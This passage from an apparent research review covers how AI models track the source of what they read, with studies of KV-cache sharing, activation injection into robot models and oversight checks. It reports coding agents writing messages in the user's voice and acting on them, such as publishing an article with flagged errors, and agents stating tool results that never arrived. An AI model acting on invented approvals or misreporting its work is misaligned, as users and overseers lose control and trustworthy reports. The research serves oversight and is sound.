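Without feedback, the advantage for self-generated words was reversed. The models answered "external" for 76% of the supplied words, but also for 62% of their own, crediting most of the words they had generated to the user. They leaned towards "external" whatever the source, so the 76% doesn't show that they remembered supplied words well. A model that always answered "external" would score 100% on supplied words and 0% on its own without remembering anything.

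To separate this lean from real discrimination, the researchers used a standard measure:

d′ = z(H) − z(F)

H is the share of the model's own words that it correctly calls internal, F is the share of supplied words that it wrongly calls internal, and z converts a share into standard deviations on a bell curve. A model that can't tell the sources apart scores 0, even if it strongly favors one answer. With the averages in the table, H is 38% and F is 24%, which gives a d′ of about 0.4. But most of the models scored close to 0 without feedback, while Llama 3.3 scored about 2.0 with 10 pairs and 1.6 with 20. One of the larger Gemma models got all of its own words wrong in 376 of 400 conversations.

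Ranjan and colleagues compare this bias with a similar one in people, and suggest that supplied words carry richer features, as source-monitoring theory would predict. For models with a d′ near 0, a simpler explanation is enough, namely that they had no usable information about the source and gave a default answer.

Feedback removed the lean but did not raise average accuracy. This is surprising, because the feedback on the word pairs told the model what kind of trial it had just completed, so the conversation contained the answer. The averages again combine very different models. With 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 improved to a d′ of about 2.3, while the standard 12-billion-parameter Gemma fell to −0.95. Gemma was wrong more often than if it had been guessing, so it had some information about the source but used it backwards. Feedback also made copying errors more common.

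The models' confidence didn't help identify their errors. After the delay, average confidence in right and wrong answers differed by a thousandth of a point on the six-point scale. With feedback and 10 pairs, Llama 3.3 tended to be more confident when it was wrong, even though it was right more often than before.

The test measured memory only in a limited sense, because the questions came in the same conversation as the word pairs, and a person could have answered them all by rereading the transcript. A model that failed may still have had the information but failed to look it up. The researchers also left the maximum length of text each model could process at their software's default. If a long conversation exceeded that limit, the earliest pairs would no longer have been available to the model. This could not easily explain why Llama 3.3 differed from the other models in the shortest conversations.

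### Pictures with the wrong caption

Text from a user and text from a model can look alike. A picture and a caption are much easier to tell apart, and Hua and colleagues used them to find out what a model relies on when it reports from one source and not the other. When a picture and its caption did not match, vectors they trained made a model report from the wrong source. They also gave this task to 11 vision-language models without vectors.

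Their score, selectivity, is the share of usable answers that describe the requested source minus the share that describe the other one. If a model gives 100 answers, of which 84 describe the requested source, 12 describe the other and 4 are unusable, its selectivity is (84 − 12) / 96, or 0.75. A model that picked a source at random would score 0.

Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored close to 1. Many smaller models did much worse, and InstructBLIP-7B, an older model, reported from the wrong source more often than from the right one. Models trained with special markers at the start and end of each image did better, but they are also the newer models, so the markers may not be the reason.

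Hua's team tested the markers directly in the best model from each of three families by changing the labels around the picture and the caption. In some trials they removed the image markers and the word "Caption". In others they swapped the two, so that "Caption" introduced the picture and the image markers enclosed the text.

| Change | Selectivity if models used only the markers | Selectivity if models used only the content | What happened |
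|---|---|---|---|
| Markers removed | About 0 | Unchanged | Lower, but well above 0 |
| Markers swapped | Negative | Unchanged | Lower, but still above 0 |

The models evidently used both kinds of cue and relied more on content when the two conflicted. This makes sense given how differently pictures and text enter the network. Before the language model's first layer, a simple classifier could tell image tokens from caption tokens without error.

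A positive score with swapped markers is not really a mistake, because if someone puts image markers around a sentence and asks what is in the image, describing the actual picture is a sensible answer. The result for captions is more worrying. A caption looks like any other text, and without the right markers, the models' performance on questions about it fell to about chance, though they still answered questions about the image well.

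The wording of the question mattered as well. When the researchers called the same sentence "text", Qwen2.5-VL-32B found it with or without markers. When they called it a "document", the model depended heavily on the label, since a short sentence looks like text but not like a document.

Markers also affect the activations at other tokens. Hua and colleagues recorded the activations at the picture and caption tokens while the markers were present, then removed the markers and put the recorded activations back. In Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-32B, selectivity for captions recovered from near chance to about 0.6. The model had apparently copied some of the markers' information into the tokens they labeled, so it could still use that information without the markers.

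An agent often works with several sources that are all text, such as an email, a web page, a log and the user's instructions. No cue distinguishes these as strongly as the difference between a picture and a sentence, so the results for captions are probably a better guide here than those for images.

### Two copies of a model that share a memory

In some multi-agent systems, agents pass information to each other without using text. While a model reads, it stores two vectors for each token at each layer, a key and a value, which attention later uses to find and retrieve information. Another model can read this store, called the key-value cache, directly. In *Mine or Yours?*, Xu (2026) tested whether a model that reads its partner's cache can still tell its own instructions from its partner's.

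Xu gave two copies of the same model, a receiver and its partner, the task of choosing a delivery service. Each copy got a private card with a priority, such as fastest delivery for one and highest reliability for the other. Both cards also named the participants and listed the priority of a bystander, Robin, but only the partner's card mentioned a surcharge for packages sent on Thursdays. The receiver then answered multiple-choice questions while reading the partner's cache. A question about the surcharge tested whether the partner's information had reached the receiver, and another asked the receiver which priority it had been assigned at the start.

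The receiver gave the right surcharge every time. The table shows how often it also gave the partner's priority as its own. The trials that used the cache had 600 sets of cards.

| How the partner's information reached the receiver | Qwen3-4B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Not at all | 0% | 0% |
| Cache laid over the receiver's own text | 49.3% | 49.1% |
| Cache placed in front of the receiver's text | 5.0% | 43.4% |
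| Short text message, signed by the partner | 0% | 0% |
| Short text message, unsigned | 14.6% | 0% |

"Laid over" means that the partner's tokens have the same position numbers as the receiver's. A model that ignored ownership would be expected to produce the result of about half, because each priority belonged to the receiver as often as to the partner. When Xu swapped the two copies' priorities, the receiver still tended to choose the same priority as before, so it was choosing on some basis other than whose priority it was.

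Having the partner's name in the cache hardly helped. Xu rewrote the partner's card in the third person to make explicit that another participant had received the priority, but Qwen still claimed that priority as its own in 48% of answers.

The error also changed how the model explained its past choices. In one example, Qwen had chosen a plan for its reliability and written a note giving that reason. After Xu linked Qwen to its partner's cache at double weight, Qwen wrote that it had chosen a different plan because that plan was fastest. It also gave the partner's code word as its own. Ou's models invented a similar history for their altered requests, but in Xu's test the false content was another agent's real instruction.

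Moving the cache in front of the receiver's text nearly eliminated the error in Qwen but did not help Qwen tell whose priority was whose. When asked for the partner's priority, Qwen answered correctly in 17.3% of cases before the move and 12.8% after it, usually naming Robin's priority instead. After the move, both models correctly named their own priority as well as the partner's in only about one case in nine.

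With the cache in front, Llama said in only 5.8% of cases that it was currently using the partner's priority, but it still named that priority as its original assignment in 43.4%. An overseer would therefore get a much better answer by asking what the agent was doing now than by asking what its instructions had been.

Xu also asked the receiver whether someone had inserted another participant's memory into its own. At double weight, Qwen answered yes 96.1% of the time, compared with 1.1% without a link. But it also answered yes 93.9% of the time when the inserted cache was a copy of its own. As in the injection experiments with pushing prompts, the model detected something unusual but could not identify its source.

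Xu tested two small models on invented tasks, using a link built for the experiment. The link arranges positions as published systems do, but those systems differ in other ways, and some add signals that mark which stream a token belongs to. The signed message is the most useful comparison for anyone designing such a system. When a partner's priority was sent as labelled text, it never became the receiver's own, though the message was also shorter than the cache and came after the receiver's card rather than over or before it.

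### Coding agents that credit the user with their own words

During 2026, several people reported that coding agents had written an instruction themselves and then treated it as the user's. *The worst bug I’ve seen so far in Claude Code* (Dwyer, 2026) describes two cases from January involving Anthropic's coding agent. In one, Dwyer had asked it to preview an article and list the five worst typos or errors. It found five, and then wrote, "Those are all intentional actually, leave them as is. Please deploy." It published the article with the errors. When Dwyer asked about this, the agent replied, "Ha, no that was your message!"

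In the other case, the agent asked whether it should continue searching for flights. It then answered its own question with thanks and small talk, and added that the user would check the remaining routes by hand.

Other users have reported similar cases:

- In Dwyer (2026), in *Claude mixes up who said what*, a follow-up from April, one example comes from a Reddit user whose agent wrote an instruction to shut down a machine with an H100, an expensive AI chip, and then attributed it to the user. In another, the agent asked whether it should commit its progress and took its own question as approval.
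- The LessWrong post *Claude Code sometimes hallucinates user messages* describes agents that were monitoring training runs in a loop. Between checks, the agent wrote itself a message that began with the word "Human", sometimes with an instruction to monitor differently, and then complied. The writers saw this with both Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7.
- A user of Cursor, a coding tool from another company, reported in *Agent appears to inject fake user_query / Human transcript* that an agent had offered several options, after which a message choosing option B appeared. The user had not sent it. The agent carried on as if the choice were real.
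- A list of Claude Code problems kept by yurukusa (2026) includes a case in which Opus 4.8 invented both the output of a program and an instruction from the user. The list links such inventions to cancelled operations that leave the model with an empty result where it expected output.

These reports show that the problem occurs, but not how often. People are most likely to notice it when the invented message permits something they didn't want. Dwyer saw it several times in one day and then not for months.

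Two different faults could produce the same text on the user's screen.

| | Error in the model | Error in the software |
|---|---|---|
| What goes wrong | The model writes a message in the user's voice and acts on it | The program that passes messages to the model puts the user's label on text from elsewhere |
| Where the raw record has the text | In the model's own output | In a message labelled as the user's |
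| Whether the model misjudged the source | Yes | No, because the label it received was wrong |

Dwyer at first suspected that the software was labelling the model's internal reasoning as messages from the user. If so, the agent's reply about the typos accurately described a false record. In an update to the April article, Dwyer reports that readers questioned this explanation because people had seen similar behaviour in other interfaces and with other companies' models. One apparent pattern was that it happened in conversations close to the maximum length the model can process.

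An error in the model is easy to explain in principle. A language model learns to predict all kinds of text, including what users write, and further training teaches it to stop at the end of its own turn. If it fails to stop after asking "Shall I commit this?", it is likely to write the user's approval next and then read that approval as part of the conversation. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion* (Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell, 2026) finds that models judge who is speaking more by how a text sounds than by its label. A model could therefore mistake an approval it wrote in a user's style for a real one.

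The messages that began with "Human" and the case from Cursor fit this explanation best. A fault confined to Claude Code would not affect Cursor, though each program could have a fault of its own. Ranjan and colleagues found a lean towards "external", which is also consistent with this explanation. But they tested other models on single words, and a tendency to credit the user when asked is different from writing the user's message unprompted.

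There is also firm evidence of software errors. In release notes for Claude Code that were public by June 2026, Anthropic says it fixed a fault that treated messages from scheduled tasks and from other web services as keyboard input. Such a message could approve an action awaiting the user's permission. After the fix, the software classifies these messages as notifications, which can't approve anything in the agent's automatic mode. This fault does not explain the typo case, where the text read like the model's own invention and, as far as Dwyer's account shows, no scheduled task was involved.

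As of December 2026, Anthropic does not appear to have published an explanation of the cases that users reported. The closest is one line in another set of release notes, public by July, where Anthropic says that notices about background tasks now state explicitly that no human input has occurred, which prevents the agent from acting on "fabricated in-transcript approvals". This confirms that agents could act on approvals nobody gave. The word "fabricated" suggests that the model wrote those approvals, but Anthropic does not state this.

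A comment on the LessWrong post shows how such a notice might be involved. Opus 4.6 had asked whether to commit some changes. A notice then reported that a background agent had finished, and the words "Yes, please commit" appeared right after it, though the user had not typed them. Perhaps the notice arrived where the user's answer would normally come, and the model generated one. When the user objected, the model wrote that the message had appeared to come from the user and that it would disregard it.

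Classifying a message as a notification prevents it from approving an action, however the model interprets it. Adding a sentence that says no human has spoken helps only if the model takes it into account, and a plain statement of ownership made little difference in Xu's experiment. That experiment used much smaller models and a shared cache, so the sentence may well work better here.

According to ActuIA's *Claude Opus 4.8*, developers can also now insert system messages while an agent is working, for example to change its permissions, instead of putting them in the user's turn, where they would appear to come from the user. But the user's turn still contains text from other sources. On 4 November 2026, Anthropic (2026) moved text that an extension attaches to a user's prompt from a system message back into the user's turn. An agent that attributes this text to the user is following the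 text's label, even if the user never wrote or saw it.

The agent's behaviour alone also isn't enough to tell the two faults apart. Anthropic's engineering blog describes another fault in Claude Code, which kept deleting the model's earlier reasoning. The agent continued working with less and less record of the reasons for its actions, and users saw it forget things, repeat itself and choose odd tools. This looked like a weakness of the model, and several human and automated reviews had missed the fault. Asking the agent who wrote a message is also unreliable, as Lindsey's prefill test showed, and a screenshot shows only how the software displayed the conversation. Only the raw record of what the program sent to the model and what the model wrote back would settle a case.

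## Applying the tests to robots

A robot's movements are a second source of evidence, alongside its reports, about what it has registered. A chat model that falsely reports a cup produces only a sentence, but a robot might also reach for the cup, or deny that there is one and reach anyway.

### Where a robot's account can part from its sensors

A typical VLA adds an output stage for movements to the encoder and language model of a VLM, and some agents also carry a memory from one frame to the next. A false object can enter at any of these points:

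- Image encoder: every later stage receives the wrong scene, so the robot's words and movements will probably agree with each other and both be wrong. When Bhosikar, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *Spoofing the Latent State*, made a planner's encoder register a block in the wrong place, its success rate fell from 87% to 32%.
- Language model: an injection or a strong expectation can change the robot's answer after the encoder has processed the picture correctly. The movement changes too only if the output stage draws on the same activations.
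- Memory: a false object can persist after the camera has stopped supporting it.
- Action output: an error here can change the movement and leave the words alone.

A model's design determines how easily its words and movements separate. In OpenVLA, an open model with 7 billion parameters, the language model itself outputs movements as special tokens. In Physical Intelligence's π0.5, a separate network called the action expert reads the language model's activations at every layer and generates the movements. Many VLAs output only movements, so they can't answer questions about what they see.

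### Steering how an arm moves

Häon, Stocking and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic Interpretability for Steering Vision-Language-Action Models*, steered VLAs through individual neurons. They worked on the feed-forward layers, which process each token position separately and compute

FFN(x) = Σ fᵢ(x) wᵢ

Here fᵢ(x) is how active neuron i is for input x, and wᵢ is a fixed vector that the neuron adds to the residual stream, multiplied by fᵢ(x). Converting wᵢ into word probabilities shows which words the neuron makes more likely. The researchers chose neurons that made words such as "fast", "slow" or "up" more likely, and replaced their activity with a constant.

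In simulation, they steered OpenVLA on ten household tasks. The arm's hand moved about 28% further on average with the "fast" neurons than with the "slow" ones, although the difference ranged from almost nothing to large depending on the settings. Steering with "up" neurons had a much larger average effect in the later half of the layers than in the earlier half.

They then tested π0-FAST, a model with 3 billion parameters, on a physical UR5 arm. The "low" neurons made the arm carry a toy penguin closer to the table, but the "high" neurons had little effect on its path. In the speed test, the arm always executed the unsteered movements, so only the predicted movements were measured. The "slow" neurons affected these predictions, but the "fast" neurons had little effect. Random neurons had little effect, and adding words such as "low" to the instruction had less effect than steering.

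The result shows only that neurons linked to words can still influence movement in a model trained to output actions. An injected object would need that influence to make the arm reach. Slowing the arm through this steering does not involve any misperception.

Strong steering can also make the robot fail its task. In *Closed-Loop Neural Activation Control in Vision-Language-Action Models*, Babu, Kotevska and colleagues (2026) held such neurons at a high constant value in OpenVLA. Average success fell from 71.4% to 27.4% when they steered for height and to 1.8% when they steered for speed. The arm's fastest stretches became faster, but its average speed across the four sets of tasks fell from about 14.2 to 12.3 centimetres per second.

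The researchers then used a controller, trained by reinforcement learning, to adjust the steering at every step. Success rose to 73.9% for height and 76.1% for speed, but the average speed stayed at 14.2 centimetres per second, so the controller may have preserved success on these tasks partly by steering very little. On another set of tasks, it raised average speed from 16.9 to 21.4 and success from 40% to 48.9%. A test for false perception therefore needs a control for general disruption. Otherwise, researchers will mistake a malfunctioning arm for one that has registered a false object.

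### Replaying one task in another scene

In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) made a much larger change. They recorded a model's activations at every step while it completed one task. They then gave it a different scene and instruction, and wrote the recorded activations over the new ones at the positions that produce movements. In π0.5, they did this in the last two of the action expert's 18 layers.

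At each step, the researchers checked whether the movement was closer to the recorded task or to the new task in front of the robot, and excluded near-ties. π0.5 followed the recorded task 99.6% of the time across 1,968 episodes and completed the new task in only 2.6% of them. A random vector of the same size did not have this effect.

The result varied between models. Two other models, OpenVLA-OFT and X-VLA, also scored above 96%, though for X-VLA the researchers excluded 60% of steps as near-ties. SmolVLA scored 52.1% and GR00T N1.5 scored 57.0%, near the 50% expected by chance, yet neither ever completed the new task. In SmolVLA, replaying activations in the action expert sent the arm to the wrong places, while replaying them in the language model mostly made the arm stall.

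The team repeated the experiment with π0.5 on a physical UR10e arm. When instructed to put a soft toy in a bowl, the arm instead performed a recorded block-stacking task in all 26 trials. With the tasks swapped, it performed the recorded task in 18 of 26 trials. It never did so without a replay, and did so once in 48 trials with random vectors.

The researchers also moved the object 10–15 centimetres from where it had been during the recording. In all 50 trials the hand went to the old position. It picked up the wrong block if there was one there and otherwise closed on nothing. Without the replay, the arm went to the object's new position.

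The replay replaced nearly everything that determines the movement, so the arm was close to playing back a recording, though a person watching might conclude that the robot had hallucinated a block. On the physical arm, the researchers even reused the random noise from which π0.5 generates its movements. Full replacement was not essential, since halving the injection strength in simulation gave the same result. However, the researchers did not touch the language model, which presumably continued to represent the real table. If the robot could answer questions, it might have described the table correctly while reaching for a block that was not there.

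Information can also be present in a VLA without affecting what it does. When Grant and colleagues instructed π0.5 not to do a task, it completed the task in 96.7% of 30 trials, compared with 86.7% under the normal instruction. Yet a simple classifier could use the activations of each language-capable model to identify which kind of instruction it had received, with over 99% accuracy. An overseer who found the right instruction, or the right object, in a robot's activations could not assume that the movement depended on it.

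### Steering robots that navigate

In *What do VLM-Based Vision-Language Navigation Models Rely on*, Makowski, Gode and colleagues (2026) applied neuron steering to DualVLN, a model that follows spoken-style directions through buildings. Promoting "forward" and suppressing "turn" reduced left turns by 19.3% but right turns by only 0.8%. Promoting "left" over "right" increased left turns by 7.8% and reduced right turns by 3.0%. They ran only five episodes, so the exact percentages mean little.

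Their second experiment changed how often AwareVLN, another navigation model, writes out its reasoning before it moves. The model did so in 12% of its decisions with the camera it was trained on, and in 3% with a lower fisheye camera like the one on the researchers' robot. Adding a vector for "reason first" at increasing strengths raised the rate to 20%, 55%, 90% and finally 100%. Random vectors did not raise the rate.

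On the physical robot, an operator let the unsteered model run until it failed, then switched the vector on. Over about 40 trials, success rose from 37.2% to 74.4%. The higher figure includes the runs that succeeded without the vector, and in the other runs the steered model effectively had a second attempt. Giving the unsteered model a second attempt from the same place would show how much of the gain came from the vector. The researchers scored only whether the robot arrived, not whether the extra reasoning described the building correctly.

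These steering experiments all measure movement or how often a model reasons. None of the studies cited here injects content into an embodied agent and scores what the agent then says it sees. The closest evidence comes from vision-language models without bodies and from *ADVEDM*, which altered the image instead of the activations.

### Errors that outlast their cause

Many agents carry a belief state about their surroundings from one frame to the next, because objects stay where they are even when something blocks the view. Mistakes in the belief state also carry over, so these agents can remain wrong after the camera shows the true scene, whereas a robot that judged each frame separately would recover immediately.

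A simplified rule with invented numbers shows how. Suppose an agent's belief that a cup is present, from 0 to 1, follows

bₜ = 0.8 bₜ₋₁ + 0.2 oₜ

where oₜ is 1 if the current frame appears to show a cup and 0 if it does not. An attack has pushed the belief to 0.9 and then stops. Over the next three frames the belief falls to 0.72, 0.58 and 0.46. If the agent acts on any belief above 0.5, it continues to act as if there were a cup for two frames after the evidence has gone. With weights of 0.95 and 0.05, the belief would not drop below 0.5 until the twelfth frame.

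Mistaken actions can prolong the error. An arm that has reached for a cup that isn't there may have knocked something over or blocked its own camera, and returning to clean images does not undo these effects.

In *ARB4WM*, Zhang, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested agents with learned belief states of this general kind. The agents use world models, which are networks that predict how a scene will change. An agent's belief at each step depends on its previous belief, its last action and the new image. The researchers added small disturbances to the images and measured the agents' performance on simulated control tasks. The table gives average scores for two of the four agents on four tasks. Higher scores are better, and 1 is roughly perfect.

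| Frames disturbed | R2-Dreamer | Dreamer-InfoNCE |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.58 | 0.51 |
| First half of the episode | 0.75 | 0.68 |
| Second half of the episode | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Every second frame | 0.77 | 0.73 |
| Every fourth frame | 0.94 | 0.91 |

Disturbing the first half of the episode hurt performance more than disturbing the second half, although both covered the same number of frames. Zhang and colleagues attribute this to errors that remain in the belief state after the disturbance ends. The scores are also consistent with a physical explanation, in which an agent that loses its balance early spends the rest of the episode recovering, even with an accurate belief. Researchers could test these explanations by resetting the belief state at the halfway point while leaving the simulated body where it was. If performance recovered, that would indicate that errors in the belief state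 had caused the extra loss.

The last row suggests that persistence has limits. With three clean frames for every disturbed one, the agents performed almost normally.

Memory can also be stored as images or text. Makowski and colleagues blurred the past images that four navigation models keep, starting with the oldest. For one of the models, AwareVLN, blurring half of the images lowered success only from 58% to 49%, but blurring 90% lowered it to 16%. The researchers suggest that AwareVLN's written reasoning, which restates its progress, can compensate for damaged images. The same text could presumably preserve a false claim, such as that the robot had already passed the kitchen, after the images that prompted it were gone. The researchers also suggest that near the end of a route, the model's belief that it has finished competes with its instructions, but they did not measure that belief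 directly.

### Whether the words fit the scene and the movement

Some driving models write a short explanation before they choose a path. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, split each explanation into a scene description, a reason and a manoeuvre, such as yielding or keeping to the lane. They then compared these parts with one another, with the camera image and with the planned path.

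They trained a model called Pinocchio to make five such comparisons and used its scores to train a driving model further. The table shows how often Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro rated each comparison consistent on about 20,000 driving scenes from Germany.

| Comparison | Trained by imitation only | Also trained for an accurate path | Also trained for an accurate path and consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
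| Description fits the camera image | 48.0% | 51.7% | 69.2% |
| Reason follows from the description | 68.5% | 72.7% | 86.4% |
| Manoeuvre follows from the reason | 95.1% | 95.5% | 97.3% |
| Path carries out the manoeuvre | 60.1% | 73.6% | 82.5% |
| Path fits the reason | 43.2% | 59.1% | 71.1% |
| All five | 27.7% | 43.4% | 61.4% |

The first row matters most to anyone who relies on the model's account of the road. After imitation training, fewer than half of the model's scene descriptions matched the image. Training for a more accurate path hardly improved the descriptions, so a car can drive more like a person without describing the road much better. The consistency training improved them more, and the resulting path was only about 4% further from the human driver's than with training for accuracy alone.

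The inconsistencies also tended to occur together. If the five comparisons failed independently, the model trained by imitation would pass all of them about 8% of the time (0.480 × 0.685 × 0.951 × 0.601 × 0.432), but it passed all five in 27.7% of cases. Some overlap is inevitable because the last two comparisons use the same path.

Gemini both labelled Pinocchio's training data and scored the results, so the driving model may have learned Gemini's particular preferences. In a sample of 100 explanations, Gemini agreed with the majority of four human judges on 87–95% of the clear cases, depending on the comparison.

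The team also edited hazards, such as fires and falling cyclists, into 66 road scenes. In one scene, the model trained only for an accurate path wrote that it should slow down but planned to speed up. Alpamayo 1.5, an openly available driving model, wrote that it would yield and then steered without braking. The model trained with Pinocchio planned to brake.

That example is better than the typical result. The model trained with Pinocchio produced a path that responded to the hazard in 31.8% of the scenes and reasoning that did so in 18.2%, but the two matched in only 7.6%. Foutter and colleagues describe this as 1.6 times Alpamayo's rate, but with 66 scenes the difference is about five successes against three. The percentages imply that in roughly 16 scenes the path responded appropriately without a matching explanation. Visual information may have affected the car's movement without going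 through the written reasoning, or the car may have slowed down for some other reason.

Only the first of the five comparisons can expose a false observation. A model that brakes for a pedestrian who isn't there, as one did in *ADVEDM*, can pass the other four. Foutter and colleagues acknowledge that even a fully consistent explanation may have played no part in choosing the path. They define a stricter test, in which someone overwrites part of the explanation and checks whether the path changes to match. If "keep lane" is changed to "turn right" and the car still goes straight, the explanation was not controlling the path. They consider this impractical as a training method, but it would be feasible as an occasional check.

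### Checking an action against the plan before carrying it out

An overseer can also compare what a robot says with how it moves while it is working. *Do What You Say* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes SEAL, a system built for a version of the π0 robot model. This version writes a plan, lists what it has done and states its next step. SEAL generates ten candidate movement sequences for that step and simulates where each would lead. GPT-4o then compares the predicted final image with the plan, and the robot carries out the first sequence judged to match.

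On familiar simulated tasks, SEAL succeeded 94–97% of the time. When the researchers changed the camera angle and background, it succeeded 45% of the time, more than 17 percentage points above the next-best method. On new combinations of familiar tasks, it improved on earlier work by up to 15%. The model's plans were usually right, and most failures came from movements that did not follow them, such as picking up the cream cheese when the plan named the soup.

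The experiments took place in simulation, where SEAL could predict outcomes by running copies of the simulator. A physical robot would need a learned world model or a detailed digital copy of its surroundings, and errors in either could make a bad movement look safe. SEAL also can't help if none of the ten candidates would work.

SEAL compares the movement with the plan but does not check whether the observations behind the plan are true. How it responds to a false observation probably depends on the kind of error. If the plan is to pick up a cup that isn't there, no candidate movement should end with a cup in the gripper, so repeated rejections could reveal the problem. If the robot wrongly states that the soup is already in the basket, it will move on to the butter, and SEAL will accept a movement that picks up the butter. Catching this second error would require a separate check of the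 "done" list against the camera image.

### When a less accurate view helps

Success at a task is also weak evidence that a robot has observed it correctly. In *Probing an Embodied LLM* (Zenkri and Brock, 2026), OpenAI's o1 directed a robot arm to solve a lockbox, a puzzle with four sliding or turning parts that block one another in ways the model had to discover. At each step, o1 described what it observed, chose a part to move and gave a reason. It received colour images, colour images with depth, or a text description of the parts' true positions.

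With each kind of input, o1 solved the puzzle in 8 of 10 trials within 20 steps. It reached that rate by step 11 with colour images and by step 15 with the true positions. However, its descriptions were more accurate with the true positions, where it misjudged the effect of its last action in 4.9% of steps, compared with 21.7% with colour images and 26.8% with added depth.

The 4.9% amounts to six errors in four of the ten trials. These errors are clear examples of false reports without any perceptual difficulty, because the correct positions were in the text.

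To test whether errors can help, Zenkri and Brock moved the puzzle into a text simulation and gave GPT-4o false information about the result of its last action at controlled rates. GPT-4o solved 23.3% of trials with accurate information and about two thirds when 40% of the results were false. Success fell again at higher rates. With accurate information, GPT-4o repeated the same sequence of failed actions in about 80% of trials, and repetition was least common at the 40% rate. False results may have helped by breaking these loops.

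The difference in the physical experiment rests on ten trials per condition, and the simulation used a different model. Both models are old, and the researchers say that newer ones may behave differently. Even so, an overseer who judged the robots' observational accuracy by task success would have ranked these conditions in the wrong order.

### A proposed test for a robot arm

The following design is a proposal, without results. It combines an injection with a question and a movement to test whether a false object affects what a robot says, what it does, or both.

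The test needs a model that uses the same language model to write answers and to move an arm, such as the one Wu and colleagues trained. The researchers first check that it can name objects on a simulated table and recognise when the table is empty. If it needs extra training for this, the training should contain no injections.

The instruction is to pick up whatever is on the table and to stay still if the table is empty. It doesn't mention a cup because *HEAL* found that models often plan to use objects mentioned in an instruction even when the objects are absent.

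To make the vector, the researchers record activations at the image positions while a cup stands at one of two marked spots, left or right, and subtract the activations for the same table without the cup. During a trial, they add the vector only at the image positions that cover one spot. If the arm registers a cup there, it should reach towards that side, but if the vector merely disrupts the arm, the arm should show no preference for that side.

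Asking the robot a question could change how it moves. The researchers therefore save each trial just after the injection begins and continue it as two copies. In one, the model answers the three-field question about the scene and any injected thought, while in the other it only moves. A reach counts if the hand comes within 5 centimetres of the marked spot and the gripper closes.

| Table | Injection | What the condition tests |
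|---|---|---|
| Empty | None | How often the robot reports an object or reaches by default |
| Cup | None | Whether it can report and reach for a real cup |
| Empty | Cup, left or right | The main question |
| Empty | Random vector that disturbs the output equally | Whether any disturbance has the same effect |
| Empty | Book, left or right | Whether the words follow the particular concept |
| Block on one side | Cup on the other | Whether a real object suppresses the effect |

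The first condition is essential because a robot whose training examples always included an object may reach towards an empty table out of habit. With 200 trials per condition, a rate near 50% would have a standard error of about 3.5 percentage points.

The next table interprets the main results of injecting "cup" over an empty table, provided that they are more common than in the controls.

| Stated scene | Injection report | Movement | Most likely interpretation | Next check |
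|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cup | None | Reaches | The false cup affects words and movement, and the model reports it as seen | Inject at later layers to find where the two separate |
| Cup | None | Stays still | The injection affects the words but not the movement | Ask for the cup's position, to see if more than the word has changed |
| Empty | Cup | Stays still | The model identifies the injection and does not act on it | Repeat without mentioning injected thoughts |
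| Empty | Cup | Reaches | The report is right, but the arm acts on the false cup anyway | Let the model answer first, then move |
| Empty | None | Reaches | The injection affects the movement without appearing in the report | Inject only in the action expert, then only in the language model |
| Empty | None | Stays still | The injection was too weak, or had no effect on either output | Raise the strength and repeat the controls |

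The hardest result for an overseer to handle is when the robot answers "no cup" and then reaches for one, because the answer is true. Checking it against the camera image, which shows an empty table, would reveal nothing wrong. The result would not show that the robot was lying, either. The false cup might have reached the action expert without affecting the answer, as could happen in a model built like π0.5. Or the language model might have registered the cup and left it out of the answer, as text models sometimes do with injected concepts. If injecting only in the action expert produces the same behavior, the first explanation is sufficient. If the behavior appears only when researchers inject in the language model, they should look there for a signal missing from the answer.

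The researchers also need to know how often the combination would arise by chance. Suppose that, in 200 injected trials, the model answers "no cup" in 60% and the arm reaches in 50%. If the answer and the movement were unrelated, they would occur together in about 60 trials (200 × 0.6 × 0.5). A count near 60 would suggest that the injection affects the two outputs separately. A count of 25 would suggest that they usually depend on the same internal content and that the exceptions deserve individual study.

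For a robot with a memory, the researchers can stop the injection after ten frames and keep running both copies, repeating the question at intervals. They can then measure how long the answers and the reaches each take to return to their normal rates. Resetting the memory in half of the trials would show whether the memory makes the errors persist.

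## Checking an agent's reported observations as an overseer

Software agents observe mostly through tools. The model requests a calendar lookup or a database query, and the surrounding program runs it and adds the result to the text the model reads next. An agent can report a result it expected as one it received. This error is easier to investigate than one caused by an injected concept, because the program can record every tool call and what it returned.

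### Answers written before the tool has run

*Measuring What Tool-Using LLM Agents Actually Do* (Gurram, 2026) examined 13 agents that used simulated calendar, weather, medical and retail tools. In each agent, the model had to write an action, such as a request for the weather in Mumbai, let the program run it, and then write a final answer.

In 469 runs of commercial models, no tool ran. In 462 of these, the model had written the action and the final answer in a single completion (one uninterrupted stretch of output). The program gave priority to the final answer and ended the run without carrying out the action. If such an answer gave a temperature, the model had supplied it without a tool result.

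By a judge model's combined counts, 272 of the 469 answers (58%) falsely reported a result or a completed action. Across all runs, the rate ranged from 0% for GPT-4o to 42.5% for Hermes-3-Llama-3.1-8B, according to a rule that missed about a third of the cases the judge found. The models are now old, but the simulated tools do not seem to explain the behaviour. When four OpenAI models did 80 other tasks with simulated and then real tools, they gave confident answers without a successful tool call in 13.8% of runs with simulated tools and 11.6% with real ones.

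People who read only the answers often miss this error. Three annotators labelled 100 runs with only a description of each task as a guide, and all three agreed on 91. Gurram then checked the 85 runs that had a verifiable answer against the results the tools would have given. The outcome of this check differed from the annotators' majority label on 18 runs. Judged by the true results, the check was right on 16 of these and the annotators on none. In eight of the 18, the agent had described a plausible result without running any tool.

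### Tools that fail or return incomplete data

An agent can also make false claims after a tool has run. In *When Tools Fail, Agents Fabricate*, Kaynar, Yan and Kingsford (2026) gave four agents 30 tasks with real files, databases and a local web server, and made one of the tools fail in each run. They counted an answer as fabricated if it stated wrong or unsupported values as fact. The table gives percentages of the 2,100 runs, by type of fault.

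| Fault | Correct answer | Fabricated | Admitted failure or gave no result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Partial data | 39.5 | 38.3 | 22.2 |
| Garbled output | 55.6 | 16.4 | 28.1 |
| Permission denied | 6.6 | 15.3 | 78.1 |
| Timeout | 60.0 | 14.7 | 25.3 |
| Network error | 58.3 | 13.9 | 27.8 |
| Login required | 33.3 | 13.2 | 53.4 |
| Not found | 58.6 | 11.1 | 30.3 |
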